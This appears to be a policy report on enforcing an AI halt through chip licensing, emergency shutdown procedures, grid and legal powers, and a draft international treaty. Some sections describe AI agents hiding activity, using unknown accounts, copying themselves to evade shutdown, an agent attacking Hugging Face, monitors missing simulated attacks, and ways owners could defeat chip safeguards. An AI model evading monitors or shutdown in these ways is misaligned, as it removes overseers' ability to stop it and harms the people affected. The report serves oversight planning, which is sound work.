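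Restricting a chip's memory may slow training more than it slows a chatbot. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated language models running on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, with less internal memory. A chip first reads the user's prompt, processing many tokens at once, and then writes its answer one token at a time. Cutting one kind of fast memory to an eighth of its normal size slowed the reading by up to 80% but barely affected the writing. Training also processes many tokens at once, so the same cut might slow it while leaving a chatbot usable, though long prompts would take longer to read.

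Ma and Forzani did not test the method on training. If training did slow by 80%, a 100-day run would take 500 days, but a run that takes Colossus 2 two days would still take only ten. Still, the method needs little extra circuitry and takes effect in well under a thousandth of a second. It also has no controls that software can reach, so an AI system that had taken over the computer could not use software to turn it off.

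### Secure enclosures with changeable rules

A fixed limit may become useless as training methods change. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let an authority change the rules without replacing the chips. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through this processor, which can block work that breaks the rules. It could require a licence, add up computation receipts, or limit how many other chips the AI chip connects to. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that deletes the secret keys inside, and they can also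 blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

The guarantee processor could also sign statements about the chip's work, such as how much computation went into a model, without revealing the model's weights. The same enclosure could therefore help inspectors under a treaty that allowed most AI work to continue.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study commissioned by the British government's research agency ARIA, considers adding the parts to new chips, retrofitting existing ones, or changing only the firmware. Retrofitting would bring existing chips under the rules, but workers would have to enclose millions of them without damaging them or blocking their cooling.

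The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to be less secure and to enforce simpler rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also notes that nobody has published a figure for how much the second processor would slow the chip. An AI chip moves so much data that even a small delay could reduce its performance substantially.

### What engineers have built so far

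Many of the components already exist. CNAS found that leading chips had much of the necessary security, which companies use, for example, to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones. Nvidia's H100 can count the operations it performs and checks that its firmware is genuine. Through Intel On Demand, Intel has sold server processors with features that customers pay to unlock later, which shows that licensing part of a chip can work commercially.

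Nobody has yet published a working version of the complete system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 methods of control in April 2026. It classed off switches built into chips as needing research and development, meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. It rated communication caps inside chips lower, as speculative. Petrie's off switch is a design on paper, and Ma and Forzani tested theirs only in simulation.

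The most widely used new feature is Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. It only reports on chips and has no kill switch, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported when the tool launched. According to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026), it now covers more than 100,000 chips, probably less than 1% of those sold. Nvidia is making it compulsory for specialist cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips.

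### How an owner could break the limits

Companies usually design a chip's security to keep out hackers or other customers, not the chip's owner. During a halt, the owner may be the attacker, with plenty of time to work on the chip in a laboratory. CNAS warned in 2024 that commercial security features would need hardening before anyone relied on them against such an attacker.

**Physical tampering.** If one security module controls the whole chip, an attacker has to defeat only that module. Petrie instead proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks through the chip, each controlling some essential function. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

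Petrie's design is mainly intended to withstand a secret billion-dollar effort to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A government that could attack the chips openly, perhaps with help from people who designed or made them, would be harder to stop. The design also creates a lot of work for the authority, because each block needs its own licence. With 1,000 blocks per chip and two renewals a day, its servers would have to sign 2 billion licences a day for every million chips.

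CNAS suggests making chips tamper-evident first, so that an attack leaves permanent marks. This is easier than making a chip tamper-proof, but it helps only where inspectors can examine the chip.

**Stolen signing keys.** Anyone who steals the authority's signing key can license as many chips as they like. The theft may also be hard to fix, because in Petrie's main design the matching public key is part of the circuit, so chips already made would continue to accept forged licences. Petrie suggests splitting control of each key among several organisations and using different keys for different batches of chips, which limits how many chips one theft can unlock.

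**Flaws in existing firmware.** A licence added through a firmware update would be the quickest to introduce but the easiest to attack. The H100's operation counters are accessible through firmware, and Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to catch owners who cheat. Researchers have repeatedly found ways into SGX, a protected area in Intel's processors, in one case by altering the voltage to cause errors. CNAS proposes that the security module block out-of-date firmware, so that owners have to install fixes. This works only if the flaw being fixed doesn't let owners bypass the module.

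An owner who defeats the limits on one chip may be able to repeat the attack on thousands. Inspectors would therefore still need to visit sites and test samples of chips, even if every chip had a licence.

### How long old chips would remain

Licences would not limit chips built without them. The table shows how the stock of AI chips would change if designers put licences in every AI chip sold from July 2027. It starts from about 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, assuming that sales kept up their recent pace. It does not account for chips wearing out.

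| End of year | Share with a licence if the stock grows 2.6-fold a year | Share if growth slows to 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 38% | 18% |
| 2028 | 76% | 46% |
| 2029 | 91% | 64% |
| 2030 | 96% | 76% |

At the current growth rate, licences would soon cover most of the world's AI compute. But about 84 million H100-equivalents would have been sold without them, enough for nearly 2,900 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

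These chips would go out of use only as they wore out or their owners replaced them. If they lasted six years, the last would be gone in 2033. A halt might keep them in use longer, because chips that needed no permission would be worth more. Governments would have to register and inspect them in the meantime, or buy them back.

The July 2027 date is also optimistic for anything beyond firmware. CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that it would then take another four years for enough chips to have it. If work started in January 2027, hardened licences would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. This delay is the best argument for starting before anyone has decided to impose a halt. CNAS notes that governments could require the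 features now and leave them unused until they were needed.

Chinese designers would also have to take part, because the countries that CNAS expects to coordinate can't put a licence in a Huawei chip.

### Objections and replies

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A back door is a hidden way into a system. Reber noted that the chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as in AI. Nvidia also argued that a kill switch would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

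Reber cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The US government promoted the chip in the 1990s for encrypting phone calls, and would have held keys that let it listen in. A researcher found a flaw in the scheme, few people bought the chip, and the government gave up.

Unlike Clipper, an openly documented licence would not let the authority read anyone's data, and buyers would know about it. CNAS rejects secret monitoring and insecure back doors. It would limit the requirement mainly to data-centre AI chips, so most scanners and cars would be unaffected. But openness doesn't remove the hacking risk that Nvidia raised. An attacker could still target the servers and signing keys, and one who succeeded could stop millions of chips.

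China has raised the same fear as a buyer. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, its internet regulator demanded documents from Nvidia about an alleged back door in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that one existed. The worry would be much harder to dismiss if the chips had a real off switch. A government that held the signing key could stop a rival's data centres during a trade dispute, and Washington showed in June 2026 that it was willing to cut off every foreign user of two AI models without warning. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this political objection is a bigger obstacle to remote shutdown than the engineering.

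To reassure buyers, flexHEG's designers recommend publishing the design of the security parts so that each country's experts can examine it. Buyers would also need evidence that the finished chips matched the design. Petrie suggests taking apart and photographing a random sample of chips.

Governments could also share control of the signing key. Suppose five governments each held part of it, and any three could sign a licence. A thief would need three parts to forge a licence, and no single government could stop another's chips. If all five had to sign, forgery would be harder, but any one of them could halt everyone's AI by refusing. Rival governments would have to agree on how many signatures to require before they could trust the system. They would also need a rule for when a member fails to reply, because silence has the same effect as a refusal. Nobody has built a prototype of such a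 system for AI chips.

Chipmakers also fear losing sales. Nvidia has warned that built-in switches would undermine trust and harm the American economy, and it prefers software that customers control (TweakTown, *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*). CNAS's partial answer is to reward companies for adding the features. For instance, the Commerce Department could promise to allow more sales to certain Chinese customers if the chips had adequate security. That would help Nvidia only if those customers still wanted the chips.

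Features that only report avoid most of these objections. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that checking a chip's location creates no real new vulnerability, but that being able to shut it down remotely might. Nvidia has moved towards reporting features, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that no company could stop smuggling on its own (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Reporting features can show officials that a chip is missing or in the wrong country, but someone still has to find it and switch it off.

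## Carrying out a shutdown order

After an official signs a shutdown order, an engineer at the developer, the cloud company or the data centre usually has to carry it out. If the engineer refuses, or nobody can reach them, the government has to cut the building's network connections or its electricity.

In an October 2026 white paper, Colgan and colleagues at Brown University arrange the options in six escalating steps. Cutting electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly step. The table adds the American legal powers that apply at each step.

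| Step | Who acts | Legal authority in the US | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developer, or the company using the model | None needed; some state laws require incident reports | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Voluntary disconnection, including cancelling the system's passwords | Developer, cloud company | The companies' own contracts | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
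| Shutdown by the developer | Developer | Export law, as in June 2026; the AI Kill Switch Act would add a direct power | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shutdown by the data centre | Data-centre operator | A court order | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has been compromised, and a court takes time |
| Forced network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, the data centre's landlord | Powers that are untested or meant for other purposes | Many private companies must act, and one missed connection is enough |
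| Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | No power that works quickly | Backup power takes over, or the system uses chips abroad |

To show how the early steps can fail, Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized company that licenses a frontier model, fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations, and runs it on rented chips in a shared data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting payments. The company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Nobody has a full list of the agent's accounts, so cancelling the known ones doesn't stop it. The model's original developer can't switch the agent off, because the licence gives the developer no control over the agent or the chips.

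They deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system. In a catastrophe that threatened the whole country, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. If the damage were serious but limited, they would be more likely to ask their lawyers first.

### Deciding that it is an emergency

OpenAI changed its procedures after its agent attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous. Staff must pause the agent unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, so they do not have to prove the danger before stopping it. OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

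Monitors still miss many attacks. Anthropic tested the monitor it used for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight of the attacks all ten times but failed to catch 20 of them even once.

Even after an alarm, officials may disagree about how serious the problem is. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also found no consensus on the best warning signs, and little independent checking of developers' own tests.

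The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has since proposed a five-level warning scale. At level 3, several incidents show the same pattern in different uses of AI. Signs of level 4 include widespread incidents, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, controls have fundamentally failed and few ways remain to contain the system.

A government could put data centres on standby at level 3 and let an official sign a shutdown order at level 4. Waiting for level 5 would probably mean acting too late. The scale is better suited to problems that build up over weeks than to a sudden attack, so the plan would also need direct triggers, such as a developer reporting that it can't stop its own model.

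### Reaching the building and its networks

A data centre's own staff can switch off one customer's racks of chips and leave other customers' machines running. But the operator may worry that the customer will sue, especially if it turns out that nothing was wrong. A court order would remove that worry, but the government would first have to prepare a case and find a judge. Congress could save time by protecting operators from lawsuits if they obey an official order in good faith.

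Cutting the network from outside is harder, because a large data centre usually buys connections from several carriers. If it has six, and each independently has a 95% chance of disconnecting it within an hour, the chance that all six do so is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. The landlord of a shared data centre may be able to unplug every cable in one room, so it makes sense to call the landlord before the carriers.

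The legal basis for forcing the carriers to act is also weak. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire-communication facilities, but only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Nobody knows whether a court would accept such a proclamation against an AI agent that isn't backed by a foreign government.

### Why cutting the power is a weak last resort

Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data centre's power fast enough today. They identify five ways an order to do so could fail, including difficulty finding the hardware, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules were written without considering that an industrial site might need to be disconnected urgently, or that activity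 inside one building could threaten people thousands of miles away.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the main federal emergency power, lets the Energy Secretary require companies to generate or deliver electricity. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told Spotlight PA (2026) that the Energy Department has generally used it to let power plants run as much as possible during heat waves and cold snaps.

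The law firm Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* describes a newer use of the power, a May 2026 order that lets PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, require data centres to run their own generators when blackouts threaten. Such an order relieves the grid but keeps the computers running, so it would not help to shut them down.

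A president might try to stretch the law further. The law-review essay *The President and the Power Grid* describes growing presidential control over electricity. In May 2025, for instance, the Energy Department ordered a Michigan utility to keep open a power plant it had planned to retire. But a power to require electricity supply is a doubtful basis for cutting off a data centre, whose owner could challenge the order in court.

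**Backup power.** A lawful order to the utility to cut power might not stop the chips, because data centres have batteries that take over almost instantly and generators that can run for as long as they have fuel. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which this equipment kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. It has worked well several times in Northern Virginia, the world's busiest data-centre market.

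On 10 July 2024, a protective device failed on a high-voltage line there, and the voltage dipped six times, for at most 66 milliseconds each. Data Center Dynamics reported that about 60 data centres switched to backup power. Investigators found that the data centres' own equipment, not the utility's, had disconnected about 1,500 MW of demand, according to the American Public Power Association. The National Laboratory of the Rockies notes that many data centres stay on backup power after such a switch until someone resets the equipment by hand.

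A similar event in February 2025 involved 1,800 MW. The largest came on 22 July 2026. Another line failed, and data centres using about 3,800 MW left the grid, Wharton (2026) told PJM's operating committee in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*. That is about three times the power Colossus 2 uses for computing. For the data centres, the switch to backup power was "a clean success", according to Power Magazine.

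Police could eventually stop a site by turning away its fuel deliveries. But data centres usually store some fuel, so this could take days.

Some future sites will have no grid supply to cut. By October 2026, developers had proposed more than 115 GW of off-grid gas plants for data centres (Haq, 2026, *Clean energy’s role in the AI transformation*). For comparison, PJM's entire load just before the July event was about 100 GW, Utility Dive reported. Many of these plants may never be built, but officials would have to go through the owner or the gas supplier to shut down those that are.

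**Effects on the grid.** Suddenly disconnecting a large data centre can also disturb other users' electricity supply. Power plants keep producing briefly after demand drops, so voltage and frequency rise. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* compares the loss of 1.5 to 1.8 GW of demand with a large nuclear plant coming online without warning. PJM reported no harm to the wider grid from the 2026 event, but an order to shut down a site the size of Colossus 2 should still require a call to the grid operator. The staff could then switch off the chips in ten blocks of about 125 MW, one minute apart.

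### A procedure for an emergency shutdown

Since backup power takes over when the grid fails, staff should cut the electricity between the batteries and the chips. Only people inside the building can easily do this, so a good procedure depends on reaching them quickly. The times below are only a suggestion and apply to a model that runs at several known sites.

| Minutes after the alarm | Action | Who |
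|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | Check the report with another source, and call the developer and every site that runs the model | Duty desk |
| 15–45 | Sign an order that names the model, sites, actions and expiry date | Authorised official |
| 45–60 | Check that the order is genuine | Developer and site staff |
| 60 | Cut the model's outside connections at all sites at once, cancel its passwords, and move customers to a substitute | Developer, cloud companies, site staff |
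| 60–70 | Save logs and, where possible, the contents of the chips' memory | Site staff |
| 70–80 | Stop the model's programs, then switch off the chips | Site staff |
| 80–120 | Confirm that the chips are idle | Site staff, then inspectors |
| Days or weeks later | Restart in stages | Official and developer |

If the developer can stop the model safely within minutes, it should do so without waiting for the order.

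**Contacts.** The duty desk should keep a paper list of its emergency contacts and have a separate way to reach them, because an attack might disable ordinary phones and email. Participants in one of RAND's exercises, described below, expected this problem and asked for secure communications.

**Authentication.** A forged order could shut down AI that hospitals rely on. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues more broadly that a mandatory switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. To prevent forgery, the official could sign the order with a secret key, and staff could check the signature with a public key already stored at the site. Staff should also call the duty desk back on a number from their own list. An order could require signatures from two officials, provided that deputies can sign if one is asleep or travelling.

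Staff should cut outside connections first, because this stops the harm to other organisations while evidence is being saved. All sites should disconnect in the same minute, since a copy left running at one site could continue the attack. If staff are sure which machines the model uses, they can leave the rest of the building connected. Otherwise they should disconnect every machine it might be using.

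The model's weights are normally already in storage, so staff can preserve them as evidence just by locking that copy against deletion. But the contents of the chips' working memory are lost when the power goes off, so staff have to copy them first. An eight-chip H100 server holds 640 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes to copy at 5 gigabytes per second. The procedure should set a firm time limit on copying, so that a failed backup doesn't delay the shutdown.

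Inspectors can use a site's power demand to help confirm a shutdown. Switching off 10,000 H100s, which draw about 2,000 watts each including servers and cooling, should reduce demand by about 20 MW. If demand falls by only 15 MW, roughly 2,500 chips may still be running. Inspectors could then check a random sample of chips, as auditors would for a chip registry. They also need to confirm that any chips left on for other customers aren't running the same model.

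The shutdown order should state what the developer must do before restarting the system. The developer might have to explain the failure, replace every password the system could have used, and show an independent tester that the fix works. A small group of customers could then use the system under close monitoring before everyone else regains access. A restart order needs the same authentication as a shutdown order, because an attacker could forge either.

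### An orderly halt

A halt on all training above a compute threshold could involve thousands of sites, but it would be much less rushed unless a run was about to produce a dangerous model. Developers could save their partly trained models, cloud companies could tell customers which jobs had to stop, and courts could hear objections before most deadlines.

The main difficulty is the number of sites. Suppose a halt covers 2,000 data centres, and 100 teams of inspectors each need two days to check one. The first round of visits would take 40 days. The teams should start with the largest sites, since these contain most of the chips and could finish a forbidden run soonest. Smaller sites could send signed declarations and power readings while they wait. Inspectors would also have to return, because a data centre that was idle when they visited could start training a model later.

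The shutdown also does not have to happen all at once. The 99 large AI data centres in Epoch AI's catalogue use about 16 GW for computing, four times the load that left the grid in July 2026. Spreading their shutdown over several weeks would give grid operators time to adjust. Many of the chips might stay on if the halt allowed chatbots and other approved work.

An emergency stop may lead to a longer halt. Barnett and colleagues describe a plan called "Last-minute Wake-up", for a case where governments act only after AI has done substantial harm. Governments would deal with the emergency first, then set up a worldwide system to monitor computing. Officials might have to begin the longer halt while still dealing with the emergency, so it would help to give the two jobs to different teams.

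### Keeping hospitals and utilities working

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that disruptive AI incidents may become persistent. If so, hospitals and utilities need a way to work without their usual AI even if no government orders a shutdown.

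The simplest substitute for a model that has been shut down is often the developer's previous model. The developer would keep it ready on separate chips, and customers' software would switch to it on receiving a shutdown notice. A hospital, for example, would have to test the older model on its own tasks beforehand, because instructions written for one model may not work well on another. Switching would not help if the older model had the same fault as the one shut down.

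Customers of a model that is shut down could switch to a competitor's, but they would all be switching at once. If the model had handled 30% of all requests and all of them moved elsewhere, the remaining suppliers would have 43% more requests to handle. They might not have enough chips, so governments and suppliers should agree in advance which customers get priority. Emergency rooms and power-grid operators could come first, and image generators last.

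Some tasks should have a substitute that doesn't use AI, either people or ordinary software. For example, a hospital that uses AI to check drug doses could keep enough pharmacists trained to check them by hand. The hospital would have to pay for this even while the AI is available, as it already does for backup generators.

**Exemptions.** During an emergency shutdown, exempting a hospital's copy of a dangerous model would leave the danger in place. Exemptions make more sense in a broad halt on inference, where the authority could let hospitals keep using approved models on listed chips. Each exemption should have an expiry date, and inspectors would need to check that nobody was using the chips for anything else.

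**Notice.** Customers might get only minutes' warning of an emergency shutdown, so the notice should be in a form software can act on automatically. They could get weeks' warning of a halt, with later deadlines for essential services. When Fable and Mythos went offline in June, customers that had already tested an older Anthropic model for their work would have been much better prepared.

Planners should also estimate the side effects of a shutdown. Officials in RAND's exercises wanted to take drastic emergency measures but didn't know what these would do to the economy or the public.

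### What to rehearse

Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers set clear rules for escalating an incident and practise them regularly. A government could test the procedure above by running such drills with developers, data centres and the services that depend on them.

| Drill | What it tests | Possible standard |
|---|---|---|
| An unannounced call at 3 a.m. | Whether the contacts answer and have the power to act | Someone able to carry out a shutdown answers within 15 minutes |
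| A mixture of real and forged practice orders | Whether staff can tell them apart | Staff reject every forgery and accept every real order |
| Switching off a few racks | Whether the power switches work while the backup supply is on | The chips are off within 20 minutes of the agreed time |
| A day on the substitute model | Whether a hospital or utility can manage without its usual AI | No essential service stops |
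| A practice restart | Whether the logs and saved weights are complete | Investigators can reconstruct what happened |

Governments have mostly practised making decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran in 2025 on a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". Participants played senior American officials advising the president after a huge cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread through computer systems worldwide.

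The groups wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, but said the United States had neither a plan nor the means to carry one out. They also asked which infrastructure to unplug first and how to shut down specific machines instead of everything. In every exercise, the response depended on who was behind the attack. A Chinese attack might call for military preparations, for example, whereas a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China. Participants thought isolating compromised data centres was worthwhile in either case, so a shutdown procedure would be useful even before investigators had identified the attacker.

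Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 seats in the exercises, and analysts filled the rest. The results are therefore better evidence of what planners have overlooked than of how a real government would behave.

RAND's European branch has since run exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that without agreed thresholds, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks. The government in the scenario had funded that developer, which made acting against it politically awkward. An independent technical team and a threshold agreed beforehand would help with both problems.

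AI companies are rehearsing too. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) discusses an Axios report that they are preparing for "the day after" a major disaster, most likely a cyberattack. Lawson is sceptical and compares this with thirty years of warnings about catastrophic cyberattacks. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the companies as preparing for a political revolt against their products, which is no substitute for practising a shutdown.

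China's general emergency plan, the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025). In the United States, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) called for federal plans to detect and respond to AI emergencies.

Anthropic's shutdown of Fable and Mythos in June 2026 was the closest thing to a full-scale American test. It showed that a willing developer can withdraw a widely used model within hours, but didn't test what would happen if the developer refused or if someone had to switch off the chips.

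### When nobody knows where the copies are

A shutdown order may not stop a system that has already copied itself to unknown machines, because officials can't order an operator to switch off a machine if they don't know it is running the system. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and note that some agents already seem able to move to almost any device. They conclude that cutting the power is unlikely to work if a system can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

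Barnett and colleagues think shutting down a system is fairly straightforward while it remains in data centres, but finding every copy could become effectively impossible if it spreads to personal computers. They suggest researching last resorts such as blacking out parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. They don't know whether these would work. Either could also disable the hospitals and communications that people would need during the emergency.

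Governments can do more before a system spreads. Barnett and colleagues suggest stronger identity checks at cloud companies, banks and online job platforms to make it harder for a runaway system to gain resources. They also suggest finding and fixing security flaws in advance, and adding automatic safeguards to stock markets, power grids and supply chains so that one failure doesn't cause others. These safeguards could limit the damage even if nobody managed to find every copy.

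## Making a halt hold across countries

A government can enforce a halt only on the companies and data centres it can reach, so developers elsewhere can carry on. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

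China has enough chips to keep training frontier models if the United States halted alone. It has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, or roughly 2 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, which is enough for about 14 simultaneous 100-day training runs the size of Grok 4's. Some American work might also move abroad. Congress could forbid American companies to train models in other countries, but it would find it harder to stop their researchers from joining foreign developers.

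### What one country could achieve alone

A unilateral stop is most useful when the danger comes from a country's own models. If an American model is attacking hospitals, shutting it down helps regardless of what China does. If officials are worried about a company's next model, a six-month lead over rivals gives them time to test it and protect its weights from theft before a rival has anything similar.

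A halt might also slow rivals that rely on distillation, because they would have no newer American models to copy. Nobody knows how large this effect would be. The six-month estimate covers only the time a rival needs to catch up. It is unclear how much longer the rival would then need to build something dangerous.

The United States could make its halt conditional, for example by stopping for 90 days and extending the halt only if China stopped too. If China refused, the United States would have lost about half of a six-month lead, but American inspectors would have gained practice with the registries and checks that a joint halt needs.

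### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty to halt frontier AI development worldwide, with 15 articles and a commentary on each. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, and they think it might have to last for decades. They describe the treaty's numbers as best guesses and concede that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

The draft sets different limits for new models and for models that already exist. The last column assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

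| Training run (FLOP) | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in advance | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than 5 years |
| Above 10²³, to refine a model made before the treaty | Banned | More than 6 months |

The treaty would limit the refining of older models because it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty's technical staff could test models trained in the middle band for early warning that algorithms were improving despite the ban, and lower the limits if necessary.

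The developer would have to show its code and training data to inspectors before a run in the middle band. An American and a Chinese inspector would each have to approve the run in writing, so either country could block the other's harmless projects. The technical staff could make exceptions for work such as medicine and self-driving cars, but each country could veto these exceptions too.

Small violations would be hard to catch. The two-month fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3 described earlier takes 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, so it would need approval. But it needs only 16 H100s, the most an owner could keep without registering them.

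Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Governments would list the chips' serial numbers and locations, update the list every 90 days, and seek approval at least 14 days before anyone moved a chip. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, but many owners of small clusters would have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues want the chips in a limited number of places because today's chips can't report securely on their own use, so inspectors must be able to reach them. Chips in known places are also easier to disable if a country breaks the treaty.

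The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic because an appendix to the draft allows authorities two years to find clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. The deadlines for larger clusters are shorter: the first day for those above 10,000, day 10 for those above 1,000 and day 100 for those above 100.

Inspectors would monitor declared sites continuously, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify. A member could also request a challenge inspection of any undeclared site it found suspicious, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.

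Under the draft, no country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. That is far too few for random searches, since Parshall estimated that finding a 10²⁶ FLOP run hidden in small clusters across the United States would take 2,600 inspections a year. Inspectors would therefore need good information about where to look. The draft relies on national intelligence agencies for this, and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

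A more serious flaw is that every member of the treaty's governing council would have to approve each challenge inspection. At first, the only members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory.

The rules on research would cover hardware as well as algorithms. Researchers could not freely develop better AI chips, because more efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Such restrictions have some precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private company, although the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.

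Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. They admit that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

### Who decides, and what happens to those who refuse

The governing council would act only by consensus. A technical body below it would run the system day to day. Its director-general could change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

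Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can act quickly, and start it with these two countries because no agreement would work without them. But a quarrel over trade or Taiwan could block every decision. Other countries could suggest amendments, but could vote only if the council admitted them as members.

Members could not normally sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the treaty. They would also need permission to sell those countries other advanced chips, including the processors in modern phones. Companies in non-member countries could still rent monitored chips in a member country. The restrictions are meant to keep outsiders from building dangerous AI and to give them a reason to join, since members could keep their chips and go on using existing models.

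A country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, call for sanctions or order the country to give up chips. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions" against another member or a non-member. These include cyber-sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended, and could not annex territory.

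These deadlines are short for diplomacy, but they leave enough time for a large training run. A site the size of Colossus 2 could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about half an hour. In five days it could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The treaty would therefore depend on inspectors already inside the building who could report a forbidden run as soon as it began.

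A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions did not stop its weapons programme. One option they mention is for the United States and China to install switches that would let each permanently disable the other's chips.

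### Controlling chip production

A treaty could also limit how many chips there are to monitor. The draft would put monitors at every stage of production, from memory and processors to packaging and server assembly, and would stop AI chip production at any plant they couldn't monitor. The council could cap yearly output. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's consent, because a country could otherwise join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

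If governments couldn't prevent smuggling, they could ban AI chip production altogether. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that this would be simple because so few companies can make the chips. It estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain.

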